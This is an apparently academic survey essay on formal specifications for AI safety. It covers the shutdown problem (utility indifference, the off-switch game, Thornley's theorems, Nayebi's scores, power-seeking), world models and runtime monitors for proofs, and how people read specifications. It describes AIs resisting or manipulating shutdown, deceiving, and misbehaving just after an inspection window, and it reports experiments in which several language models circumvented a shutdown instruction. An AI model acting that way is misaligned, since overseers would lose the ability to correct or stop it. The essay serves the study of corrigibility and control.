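If the AI gets 0 points for shutting down, it protects itself from the button. If it gets 20, it tries to get somebody to press the button, and it might do something alarming to make that happen. It leaves the button alone only if shutting down earns between 7.75 and 10.25 points. That range moves whenever the AI's prospects change. For example, an AI that wins the lottery has more to lose from shutdown.

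### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, had proposed a way to recalculate the points for shutting down automatically, which he called utility indifference. Soares and colleagues worked out a version of it. Let U_N be the score for ordinary work, U_S the score for shutting down properly, and a the AI's first action. The AI then maximises U:

- If nobody presses the button, U = U_N.
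- If somebody does, U = U_S + f(a), where f(a) = (average U_N if nobody presses, given a) − (average U_S if somebody presses, given a).

When somebody presses the button, the second part of f(a) cancels the average U_S and leaves the average U_N, so the AI expects the same score from action a whether or not anyone presses. Two theorems follow. The AI shuts down after a press, because f(a) is by then a fixed number and only U_S still depends on what it does. Before a press, it will never accept even a small loss in its work to change the chance that somebody presses the button.

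The method fails the condition about other agents. Suppose the AI is writing software for the machines on a building site, and it takes slightly more effort to make them obey the shutdown button:

| Software | U_N if nobody presses | U_S if somebody presses | f | U if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines ignore the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |
| Machines obey the button | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

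The first program leads to disaster if anyone presses the button, but f compensates the AI for the whole loss. The AI therefore writes that program, which ignores the button, to save 0.1 points. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however large the loss.

The method also violates the conditions about preventing and causing a press, which the second theorem makes easy to miss. Suppose the AI will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, for an expected average of 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the average U_N, given that nobody presses, is 10. The AI builds the arm, as if pressing the button after bad news could prevent the bad news. If an existing arm pressed the button on heads, the AI would remove it.

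The theorem is still true, because it rules out only meddling that lowers the expected value of the work. Someone who read only its statement could easily think it ruled out all meddling.

Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem. They thought the problem with other agents was harder, because it comes from the compensation that makes the method work. They also assumed that somebody could write U_S, which may be difficult. On a building site, for example, halting every machine could endanger people nearby, while safely dismantling a half-finished building would require parts of the AI to keep running for days.

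Later work claims to meet more of the conditions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert a goal into one that meets all of them except the one about other agents, and an extension to cover that one. According to a forum comment by its author, *OK, so we now have n=2 people who read this*, a 2019 paper proves six such properties under stated boundary conditions, five of them taken from Soares and colleagues.

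### The off-switch game

An AI could also have a positive reason to let people switch it off, if it treats their decision as information. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that wants what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot has a plan worth U to the person, where U may be negative, and it has three options:

- It can disable its off switch and carry out the plan, which gives U.
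- It can switch itself off, which gives 0.
- It can propose the plan and wait. The person then either allows it, which gives U, or switches the robot off, which gives 0.

"The Off-Switch Game" models a robot that can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait for a person to allow or stop the plan. The plan's value to the person is U, so a rational person allows it only if U is positive. The paper proves that waiting is then never worse than the other two options, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

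The result depends on the robot's doubt and on the person's judgement. Suppose the plan is worth either 10 or −10. The table shows what the robot expects from each option, first with a person who always judges correctly and then with one who makes the wrong decision 10% of the time:

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs 10% of the time |
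|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The robot in the last two rows disables its switch when it faces the fallible judge. In this example, a robot that expects its plan to be good waits only if it thinks it is more likely than the person to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence for a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool, because giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. But an overconfident AI would treat its engineers the same way, and an AI that did judge better than its engineers would have no reason to wait for them.

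Making the robot less certain strengthens its reason to wait but makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The game also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the switch. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. They considered the distributions in the original paper unrealistic.

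Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on uncertainty. They imagined an AI that aims to give all humans as much internal satisfaction as possible but doesn't know what satisfies them. It would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the robot's goal is whatever is truly good for the person and that only the details are uncertain. Used as a specification, the game would therefore constrain an AI's goal and beliefs, and nobody knows how to read either from a neural network's weights.

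### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks what follows from an agent's preferences alone, without assuming that the agent maximises a score. In his model, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. His First Theorem applies to an agent that meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
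- It predicts what it will do at the next step and takes this into account.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button, only about the results.
- If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it doesn't mind which of them becomes more likely.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B.

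Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome without a press, and to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one.

Agents could escape this theorem by having no preference either way, but the Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will usually have one. Thornley's example is an agent that can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run, which ends in an early shutdown, or a long one. For runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. If it is indifferent between a short run with 5 facts and a long run with 3, it must prefer a long run with 4 facts to the short run with 5. The agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one.

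The Third Theorem covers cases where the agent must give something up to manipulate the shutdown button. Suppose the agent would rather discover 5 facts today and 5 tomorrow than discover 5 today and then shut down. If it is patient, it might also give up one fact today to get three more tomorrow. It then prefers 4 today and 8 tomorrow to 5 today followed by shutdown, so it will sacrifice a fact today to stay on. More patient agents will sacrifice more. Patience also makes agents useful, so Thornley sees a trade-off between usefulness and safe shutdown.

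Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that these theorems show that dangerous AIs will be hard to switch off. He describes a dog that picks up something it wants to eat, but no longer wants to eat it once told to drop it. Thornley's agent likewise chooses before anyone has asked it to shut down. A request could change its preference, because the request would be evidence that continuing is dangerous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would care whether it had ignored one. Thorstad argues that someone who expects resistance must show that agents will care very little about such requests.

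This is a good reply to a prediction that AIs will resist shutdown, but a proof of safety requires more than the absence of a good argument for danger. The theorems give a useful checklist for such a proof, because any agent guaranteed not to manipulate the button must violate at least one of their conditions. Training an agent to dislike manipulation would violate the third, but Thornley doubts that anyone could confirm that the dislike was strong and general enough.

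### Incomplete preferences

The Second Theorem also assumes that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. Thornley proposes dropping this assumption, which people often don't satisfy. For example, someone who can't choose between two careers may still be unable to choose when one of them pays slightly more. If they had found the careers equally good, the extra money would have decided it.

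Thornley's proposed agent has preferences only between histories of the same length. It prefers 5 facts to 4 whether the run is short or long, but has no preference between any short run and any long run, so it has no reason to give anything up for a longer run. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents in this way to collect coins on a grid. The agents became "neutral", choosing each possible length about equally often, and collected nearly as many coins as possible for whichever length occurred.

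Thorstad objects to what a neutral agent gives up. On some of these grids, an agent can press a button that gives it more time. If a long run offers 100 coins and a short run offers one, an ordinary agent takes the long run, while a perfectly neutral agent takes each half the time and averages 50.5 coins. The neutral agent still gets a full usefulness score, because Cullen and colleagues compare its coins with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. They acknowledge that this is not the ordinary meaning of usefulness.

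The specification may also be too lax. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that such an agent treats surviving a shutdown command as certain even when it is very unlikely. When the agent compares long runs with one another, it assumes that the run will be long, so it may prepare for survival even if the chance of surviving is one in a million.

An agent with incomplete preferences also can't satisfy two plausible rules of decision theory together when there are enough kinds of outcome, as *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble leaves the preference between them unchanged. Negative Dominance requires that an agent prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second.

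### Definitions that include the overseer

So far, the definitions have concerned the agent. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a property called shutdown instructability that also covers the person in charge. They prove that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, retention of human autonomy and avoidance of harm to the user. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates its three parts:

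- Obedience: if the person tells the AI to stop, it shuts down.
- Vigilance: the person tells it to stop whenever, given what they have seen and heard, they expect to be better off if it stops.
- Caution: shutting the AI down immediately would not, on average, leave people worse off than a baseline of zero.

Obedience, caution and vigilance together guarantee that people do no worse than the baseline on average, but only obedience is a property of the machine. An AI that runs a power grid with no backup would probably fail the caution condition even if it were perfectly obedient. A person who approves every request without reading it fails the vigilance condition.

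Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, so specifying one doesn't guarantee the other. An AI can obey a careless overseer's every command and do harm, or do good while blocking its own off switch.

### Nayebi's five scores

Nayebi starts with a negative result. Consider environments where the AI can shut itself down, tamper with its own reward, or cause disasters that its reward mistakenly counts as good. No single reward function satisfies all five conditions of Soares and colleagues in every such environment. Nayebi's alternative keeps five scores separate:

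| Score | What earns the most | What earns the least |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for a person's approval: +1 | Acting without approval, or switching itself off: −1 |
| Switch access | No change in the chance that the off switch works: 0 | The largest possible change: −1 |
| Truthfulness | Every statement is true: +1 | Any statement is false: −1 |
| Reversibility | No effect on a list of side goals: 0 | The largest possible effect: −1 |
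| Task | The best result: B | The worst result: −B |

The AI maximises a weighted sum of scores, in which the weights shrink fast enough that no gain on the lower-weighted scores can make up for a loss of deference. If B is 1, the weights could be 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. Waiting then earns 20 points more for deference than acting without approval. The scores for truthfulness, reversibility and the task can differ by at most 12, 5 and 2 points, or 19 in total, so the AI always waits.

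Nayebi proves that in a single round of the off-switch game, an AI that maximises this sum always asks for approval, preserves access to the switch, tells the truth and avoids irreversible actions. Unlike the original game's result, this holds even if the AI is certain and the person is a poor judge. In practice, such an AI would ask before every action, and a person who had to approve thousands of steps a day would probably stop reading them.

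Definitions can also make a specification vacuous. Nayebi counts the off switch as working if waiting for a person who then says "stop" would lead to a shutdown state. But the paper defines the shutdown states to include every state that results from waiting and then hearing "stop". Taken literally, this means the switch works by definition, even if someone has cut its wire. The score for switch access is therefore always 0, and the theorem that the AI preserves access is trivially true.

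One could easily define shutdown independently, for instance as a state in which the AI takes no further actions. The score would then penalise any change in the chance that the switch works, so repairing a broken switch would incur the same penalty as breaking a working one. Soares and colleagues, however, wanted a corrigible AI to repair safety measures.

The truthfulness score has a similar gap. A seller who says that a car passed inspection but omits its faulty brakes gets the top score, since every statement is true. An AI that says nothing also gets the top score. An AI that makes an honest mistake about something it can't observe gets the lowest score, so silence is often the safest choice. The person then has to decide, without the AI's help, whether to approve the plan.

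### Longer tasks and decidability

Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to agents that create other agents, which inherit the five scores. The extended theorem gives an upper limit on the chance that the AI will act without approval, lie or do something irreversible, even if it has learned the scores imperfectly. The limit depends on the largest error in the learned scores, which few people would claim to know for a large neural network.

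The extended theorem also assumes that the AI is very impatient. Let γ be the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. The theorem requires three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the weights, with the last one multiplied by B. One of those margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight because the first three weights are larger. So γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/8, which means γ must be below 1/9. The AI has to value a reward one step away at less than 1/9 of the same reward now, and a reward two steps away at less than 1/81. Larger weights don't help, because M grows with them. This is an extreme case of Thornley's trade-off between patience and safe shutdown.

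Two other parts of the theorem guarantee very little:

- Loss of control. Nayebi adds a meter that runs from 0 for full human control to 1 for none. The chance that it ever exceeds λ in T rounds is at most e^(−λ²/2T). For a reading of one half and 100 rounds, this limit is 99.9%.
- Benefit to people. The guarantee requires that the AI's worst average result on the task, among safe situations, be at least B. But B is already the best possible result, so the AI must do perfectly every time. Even then, the formula allows no error at all in the learned scores.

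Nayebi also considers agents that an attacker has rewritten. By the same reasoning as Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide, for every such agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility.

Nayebi claims that, for a limited number of steps, a fast randomised check can show an inspector whether the agent is safe without revealing anything else. Here "safe" means that the chance of a violation within those steps is exactly zero, which random sampling alone can't establish. An agent that misbehaves once in a billion runs will probably pass a million of them. An agent could also wait to misbehave until just after the inspected period ends.

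### Measuring power

People could limit an AI's power instead of describing how it should respond to a button. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state as the average value an agent could attain from it, over many possible reward functions. A state is powerful if it is a good starting point for many different goals.

Suppose each end state has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If a state leads to only one end state, the agent gets whatever reward is there, which averages 1/2. If it leads to three, the agent can choose the best. The best is below x only if all three are, which has probability x³, so its average is the area under 1 − x³ between 0 and 1, which is 3/4. With n end states, the average is n/(n + 1).

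Suppose an agent can take one path to shutdown or another that leads to any of three other end states. If shutdown has the highest reward of the four, swapping its reward with that of any other end state makes that state the best instead. There are three such swaps, so for every set of rewards that favours shutdown, three rearrangements favour staying on. Turner and colleagues proved general theorems of this kind and used them to argue that optimal agents will tend to avoid shutdown.

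These theorems are about agents that choose optimally, and they count reward functions without showing which ones training is likely to produce. Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to close the second gap. In their model, an agent has learned a reward function that works perfectly in training, and then faces a choice between shutting down and moving on to states it has never seen. Training doesn't limit the rewards of those states, so the swapping argument applies. If the agent can keep returning to one of them and cares enough about the future, swapping that state's reward with the one for shutdown turns an agent that shuts down into one that doesn't.

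Thorstad rejects the assumption that every reward function that fits the training is equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal doesn't have to learn separately not to steal an unattended albino snake. Listing more things they could do with the snake doesn't make theft more likely either. Language models also apply what they have learned to new cases, although imperfectly.

Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes three objections to Turner and colleagues. First, they argue for a claim about avoiding shutdown, which is weaker than the claim that AIs will pursue their goals catastrophically. Second, feasible technical solutions may remove the threat they describe. Third, knowing what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about what it will do. For example, most rearrangements of a doctor's preferences over treatments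 would make her dangerous to her patients, but that is no reason to avoid her. Thorstad adds that a catastrophe would badly set back many goals, and he cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, among others, for further criticism of the wider argument.

Evidence from real systems is mixed, partly because it depends on what counts as resistance. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 did so between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later told three leading models that complying meant continuing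 to ask for the next problem, and the resistance disappeared, which suggests that some of it may have been confusion about an instruction.

### Power as a specification

These criticisms concern whether AIs will seek power. A specification could still forbid power-seeking by limiting the AI's measured power, but the measure depends on the description of the world. In the example, shutdown is a single end state. If the description also includes the hour at which the AI shut down, the same machine has 24 shutdown states, and the path to shutdown now scores 24/25 against 3/4 for the other path.

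A limit on an AI's power, averaged over all possible goals, would be too strict in some cases, because charging a battery or learning a map gives an AI more options whatever its goal. It would be too lax in others, because the average gives little weight to the few abilities that matter most. An AI could give up a thousand trivial options, gain control of one weapon, and end up with a lower score. Nayebi's reversibility score has the same weakness, since it averages the effects on a list of side goals. An action that completely ruins one goal lowers the score by a tenth of a point if the list has ten goals, but by only a thousandth if it has a thousand.

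It may be better to measure people's power and require the AI to preserve it. The same formula would apply, averaged over the things people might want. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid closing an old ferry after building a bridge, since someone might want the ferry. The rule would also need a way to compare one person's loss with another's gain.

The larger difficulty is that people who can get almost anything by asking an AI would score very highly on such a measure, even if the AI could refuse them at any moment. To avoid this, the measure would have to describe what people could attain if the AI stopped helping or worked against them. The specification would then have to include a prediction of how that conflict would go, which is much harder to model than a button.

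*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) treats an agent as safe if it doesn't resist reaching a state it can't leave, such as shutdown, which avoids the need to measure power. In an extreme case, the agent gets a negative reward everywhere except in that state, where it gets zero. It shuts itself down as soon as it can, so it is fairly safe but not very useful. The framework also covers agents that do some work before they shut down. Such a specification needs a deadline, because an agent that will eventually shut down might take a century to do it.

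### Can the definitions be combined?

Some of these definitions conflict. Utility indifference makes an AI act as if nobody will press the shutdown button, while in the off-switch game the AI waits because a press would give it information about what the human wants.

They also disagree about an AI that discovers it is dangerous. Soares and colleagues and Thornley don't want it to cause its own shutdown, because an AI that wants to be off might misbehave to get itself shut down. Thorstad drops this requirement, since it might be good for an AI to encourage shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to a catastrophe. A possible compromise is to let the AI report the danger but not press the shutdown button. The specification would then have to distinguish a warning from a manipulation, which brings back the problem of defining deception.

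*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI tries to satisfy a person's preferences. The AI can block its shutdown, shut itself down or defer to the person. Nayebi combines deference, truthfulness and limits on side effects by ranking them. The ranking settles conflicts in advance, but the gaps in each definition remain, and a mistake in a high-ranking definition overrides everything below it.

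If deference is the AI's top priority, the guarantee also depends on the person's judgement. Suppose a perfectly obedient AI proposes a million-line method for controlling its successor and waits for approval. The vigilance condition requires the person to refuse if, given what they have seen and heard, they expect to be better off without the method. Someone who can't follow the method may have no grounds for expecting to be better off with it or without it. They could ask for a proof that the method is safe, but stating what the proof must show would again require definitions of harm, deception or control.

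## Can the world be modelled well enough for a proof to hold in it?

Definitions of harm, deception and control all describe what happens after an AI acts, so a proof that uses them needs a world model. A proof checker can't test whether that model is accurate, so any guarantee about effects outside a computer holds only if the world behaves as the model describes.

### A drone near a wall

Suppose a drone has to inspect a long wall without hitting it. Once a second, it measures its distance from the wall and picks a speed, towards the wall or away from it, that should bring the reading to 10 metres one second later. Its motors can manage 8 metres per second in either direction. Its engineers assume that the wind never pushes it towards or away from the wall at more than 6 metres per second, and that the sensor is never wrong by more than half a metre. They can then prove that a drone that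 starts between 3.5 and 16.5 metres from the wall always stays in that range:

1. Without wind, the drone would end each second between 9.5 and 10.5 metres from the wall, because the sensor is the only source of error.
2. The wind can move it by at most 6 metres in that second, so it ends up between 3.5 and 16.5 metres away. A similar calculation covers the moments in between.
3. Within that range, the sensor shows between 3 and 17 metres, so the drone never needs to fly faster than 7 metres per second, which its motors can manage.
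4. The next second starts within the same range, so the argument repeats indefinitely.

If the wind reaches 11 metres per second, the theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to this drone. A gust towards the wall could carry the drone 11 metres in a second and smash it, while a gust away from the wall would not. The sensor condition matters just as much. If a window makes the sensor overstate the distance by 12 metres, the drone will fly into the glass even in still air while trying to reach a reading of 10.

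Engineers can test the cases that a proof leaves out. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) did this in *ScenicProver* for a simulated drone that flies along a wall in wind and estimates its position by satellite and by camera. They assumed limits on each sensor's error only under good conditions, such as strong satellite reception or light wind. They then proved in Lean that the controllers and the filter that combines the readings work as intended. About 53% of the simulated scenes met all the conditions, so the proof covered those, and they tested the rest. After eight hours of simulation, they could claim with 99.9% confidence that the drone behaved properly in at least 99.81% of scenes, compared with 99.61% from testing alone.

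These figures apply to a simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. They also assumed limits on sensor error and on how far the drone deviates from its commands, which they say could come from manufacturers and wind-tunnel tests.

### Sound over-approximation

The model in the first example allows any wind up to 6 metres per second, so the engineers didn't have to predict the wind. It also allows wind that reverses direction every instant, which no real wind does. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation because it allows everything that can happen and some things that can't. A property that holds in every case the model allows therefore holds in every real case. Nora Ammann, now the director of ARIA's programme, uses temperature as an example in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model that only puts the temperature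 below 50 degrees can be correct without being exact, and a bound like that may be enough for a safety proof.

Engineers can also widen a model to include faults. Heersink, Sylla and Warren (2021) verified in *Formal verification of octorotor flight envelope using barrier functions and SMT solving* that an eight-rotor drone follows its commands within a margin of error, even when certain combinations of rotors are stuck at a fixed thrust.

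A model that allows for a wider range of conditions usually gives a weaker guarantee. *Provably Safe and Robust Drone Routing via Sequential Path Planning* (Chen, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) plans routes for 50 simulated drones over San Francisco. In its calculations, a drone strays at most 5 metres from its planned route in winds of up to 6 metres per second, and at most 35 metres in winds of up to 11 metres per second. The drones must stay at least 10 metres apart, so at any moment their planned positions must be at least 20 metres apart in the weaker wind and 80 metres in the stronger. If the wind is strong enough, no control rule can keep a drone within a fixed distance of its route, and the method gives no guarantee.

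A model in which anything can follow from any action is sound, because it never excludes what really happens. But no one can prove any action safe in it, so a gatekeeper that used it would refuse everything. A useful model has to include what really happens and exclude disasters that the action wouldn't cause.

### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson, whose essay Ammann was answering, doubts that anyone will manage this for the most serious AI threats. He points out that proofs work on symbols and rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules, so any proof about the physical world will be about a simplified model of it. Engineers verified the Perseverance rover's onboard software before the landing on Mars, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely, or that a defective transistor wouldn't make the software fail.

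Even with perfect rules, a prover would need data on initial conditions. To predict exactly what a virus would do to someone, it would have to know the state of that person's body. Dickson cites a project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 billion terabytes.

The proofs would also be hard to produce. In 2022, a leading simulation of one very simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and an infection can last for years. A buyer would also have to confirm that their machine matches the one in the proof, perhaps by inspecting it down to the transistors.

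Steve Omohundro replied that known physics predicts experiments under ordinary conditions very accurately, and that a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. His example is an oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. If the oscillator has energy E and the spring has stiffness k, the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. Setting a limit on the weight's movement therefore requires only an upper limit on the energy, and nobody has to calculate the weight's path or know exactly where it started.

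The example answers the objection about initial conditions for systems that have such a law. Another participant in the discussion thought complex minds built from neural networks were highly unlikely to have one. Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems are hard to predict in detail, and would constrain what they can do instead.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so if AI is dangerous enough to worry about, good world models must be possible. This doesn't follow so easily, because a planner needs only one route that works and can choose a predictable one, while a safety proof has to cover every route. People may also be unable to read the AI's model.

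### Proofs about biological hazards

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used tool for testing software, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the builders of a world model still have to convince other people that it matches reality. He would rather they worked out directly what could go wrong. His main example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that their products are safe for humans. He says such a proof would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", as well as quantum chemistry. About 40% of human RNA is unknown, and scientists recently found that some of it assembles itself into rectangles in the gut, for reasons they don't understand.

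Ammann answers that proving a virus harmless requires much less modelling than predicting an illness. Someone could compare every protein that the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair could let the virus in. Each comparison would need a model of only a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair could, the virus can't infect people. The check is an over-approximation that treats any virus that might enter a cell as harmful, so it would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

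This is a good answer to the claim that a proof would have to simulate a whole body. But Ammann concedes that the wider defence she would build around this check is beyond current capabilities. The check also covers only infection of human cells, so a virus that destroys wheat could pass.

Omohundro says that he and Tegmark meant a biosafety board, not a machine, to work out which sequences are safe. The board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else. Engineers know how to approach a theorem of that kind about a machine. But the proof would not cover the board's judgements about biology, and researchers who want a new sequence would have to wait for the board to permit it.

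### Monitors and safe modes

Joar Skalse, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI framework, points out that people already rely on guarantees from incomplete models in cryptography and aircraft control. A typical proof about encryption assumes that some calculation is too hard for an attacker. The proof is useful even though it leaves out most of the world, including attacks that measure how long the processor takes.

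Skalse and Ammann also rely on the framework's monitor, which switches the system to a safe mode when the model fails. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, worked out what such a monitor has to check. A warning that a car is within a foot of another is useless if the car can no longer stop, so the monitor has to check something earlier, such as whether the car still has room to brake. The safety proof applies if the measurements fit the model, and a fallback controller takes over if they don't.

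Mitsch and Platzer prove that the fallback restores safety in two situations. If the controller chose a bad command, the fallback can replace it before it takes effect. If the physical world has departed from the model, the proof requires the fallback to step in when the departure begins and the world to follow the model from then on.

The second condition could easily fail for the drone near the wall. Its monitor could compare each reading with the previous one plus the commanded movement. If the assumptions hold, wind and sensor error can cause a difference of at most 7 metres, so a larger one means that an assumption has failed. But a gust of 11 metres per second could carry the drone into the wall before the next reading. A wind gauge and more frequent readings would help, if the safe mode also works in that wind.

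The monitor is a program too, so it can have bugs. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes VeriPhy, a tool that turns a verified model into machine code that checks and corrects every action of an unverified controller. NASA writes monitors for experimental drones and rovers in a language called Copilot. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) presents a tool that automatically constructs a proof that a monitor's compiled code does what its author wrote.

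Hatfield-Dodds replied to Ammann that monitoring is an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is a fair objection to promises of unconditional safety, but Ammann doesn't make one. A monitor is useful for a conditional guarantee because it checks whether the condition holds. But needing one means the proof alone isn't enough, and when the condition fails, the system is only as safe as its fallback. A drone can land when its monitor detects a problem, but nobody can recall a virus after its release or make a person forget a message.

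A monitor also measures only what its designers thought to include. If an AI causes harm through something the model omits, every reading may still match the model's predictions.

### People in the model

Ammann thinks the approach works best in fields that scientists understand well and where chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate. She excludes chatbots and most problems that depend on what individuals do. Crowds can be easier to model than individuals. If each of a million households independently has a 10% chance of boiling a kettle in a given minute, the number that do will almost always be within 1,000 of 100,000, which a grid operator can plan for. The estimate fails when households stop acting independently, for example at half-time in a football final.

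Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person in the model a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe for every behaviour in the set. But if the set includes everything a person could do, someone in the model could start a war after reading any message, so no message can be proved safe. Narrowing the set requires a theory of what messages can make people do.

A commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another commenter sketched an answer that assumes fewer than N bits of information can't manipulate a person, lets the AI convey at most one bit per use, and limits the number of uses. Ammann had suggested getting down to one bit by requiring the AI to prove that its answer is the only correct one, so the AI chooses only whether to give that answer.

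The commenter acknowledged several gaps. Nobody knows N, and a thousand bits in a minute may be more dangerous than the same number over a year. The timing of answers could also leak information, as Bob told Alice about her oracle. The limit also makes it hard to ask for a new alignment method, because people would have to specify it so tightly that only one answer qualified.

### Concepts that a learned model may lack

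Engineers can write a model of a drone by hand. For an economy or an ecosystem, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that an AI may have to learn or write the model. A learned model may not contain the terms people use in the specification.

Suppose an AI learns to predict a drone's next camera image from the current image and the command. Its predictions may be excellent even if none of the thousands of numbers it works with is the distance to the nearest wall. To prove that the drone stays 3.5 metres from the wall, somebody would then have to add a function that calculates the distance from those numbers. If the function treats a reflection in a glass wall as open space, the drone can hit the glass even though the proof is valid. "Person" or "harm" would be much harder to find in the model than a distance.

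One remedy is to train a neural network to recognise the concept and use it in the specification. The theorem is then about whatever the network classifies as a person, and an AI looking for the easiest way to satisfy the specification may find cases the network gets wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy measure of harm can work well in normal situations and fail once a system optimises for it.

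A more accurate model can also lack a concept because the concept was only approximate. In relativity, observers moving differently can disagree about whether two distant events happen at the same moment. A rule that two distant machines must never start at the same moment therefore needs rewriting, though the correction is tiny on Earth. An AI's theory of minds might have no equally simple replacement for "believes" or "wants".

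People could insist on models written in terms people already use. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring models that an AI can translate into ordinary language and back with little loss, but they expect that making models readable may sometimes make them less accurate. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself be a general AI. Ammann wants human experts to write the models with help from narrow AI systems, because a fully automated process could introduce an AI's mistakes or deliberate deceptions.

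### Who can check the model

Checking a model is easier if its conditions are few and measurable. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a division of labour in which engineers prove a property in the model and then use experiments to check that the conditions of the proof hold. For the drone, they would measure the wind and the sensor's error. Different kinds of system would need different people to do this:

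| System | What the model must get right | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | The processor and what an attacker can do | Engineers and security specialists |
| Drone or aircraft controller | Limits on wind, sensor error and response to commands | Manufacturers and test engineers, in wind tunnels and flight |
| Power grid | The equipment and total demand | Grid operators, against past records |
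| DNA machine with a list of permitted sequences | The machine; the list is a separate judgement | Engineers for the machine, a biosafety board for the list |
| DNA machine that judges new sequences | Every way a sequence could do harm | Nobody at present |
| Chatbot | How each reader will react | Nobody at present |

Software is easy to check only when the proof covers a clearly bounded system. A participant in the discussion of Dickson's essay gave the example of proving that a program never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server. The model used in that proof would have to include the code of every system the program might contact.

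Past records and experiments are also weaker evidence once a powerful AI is involved, because it may create situations nobody has seen before. Dalrymple and colleagues say people should assume it will. A proof about a million-line method of controlling a more capable successor would need a model of how the successor behaves, and people would have to decide whether to trust that model before there was a successor to measure.

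## How can people tell whether a specification says what they mean?

Engineers can check a world model against wind measurements or a power grid's past records, but they can check a specification only against what people want. Mistakes in a specification can have serious consequences. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) quotes the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not implementation errors". Pollack advised reading the formal statement and its definitions, and several experiments have tested how well people can do that.

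### Experiments on reading

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to judge rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a language for describing what happens over time, such as "stay out of these squares until step 20". Participants saw a map and a rule, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, some could lose, or no plan could obey it. Judging a safety specification is similar because the reader has to work out whether it still allows anything bad.

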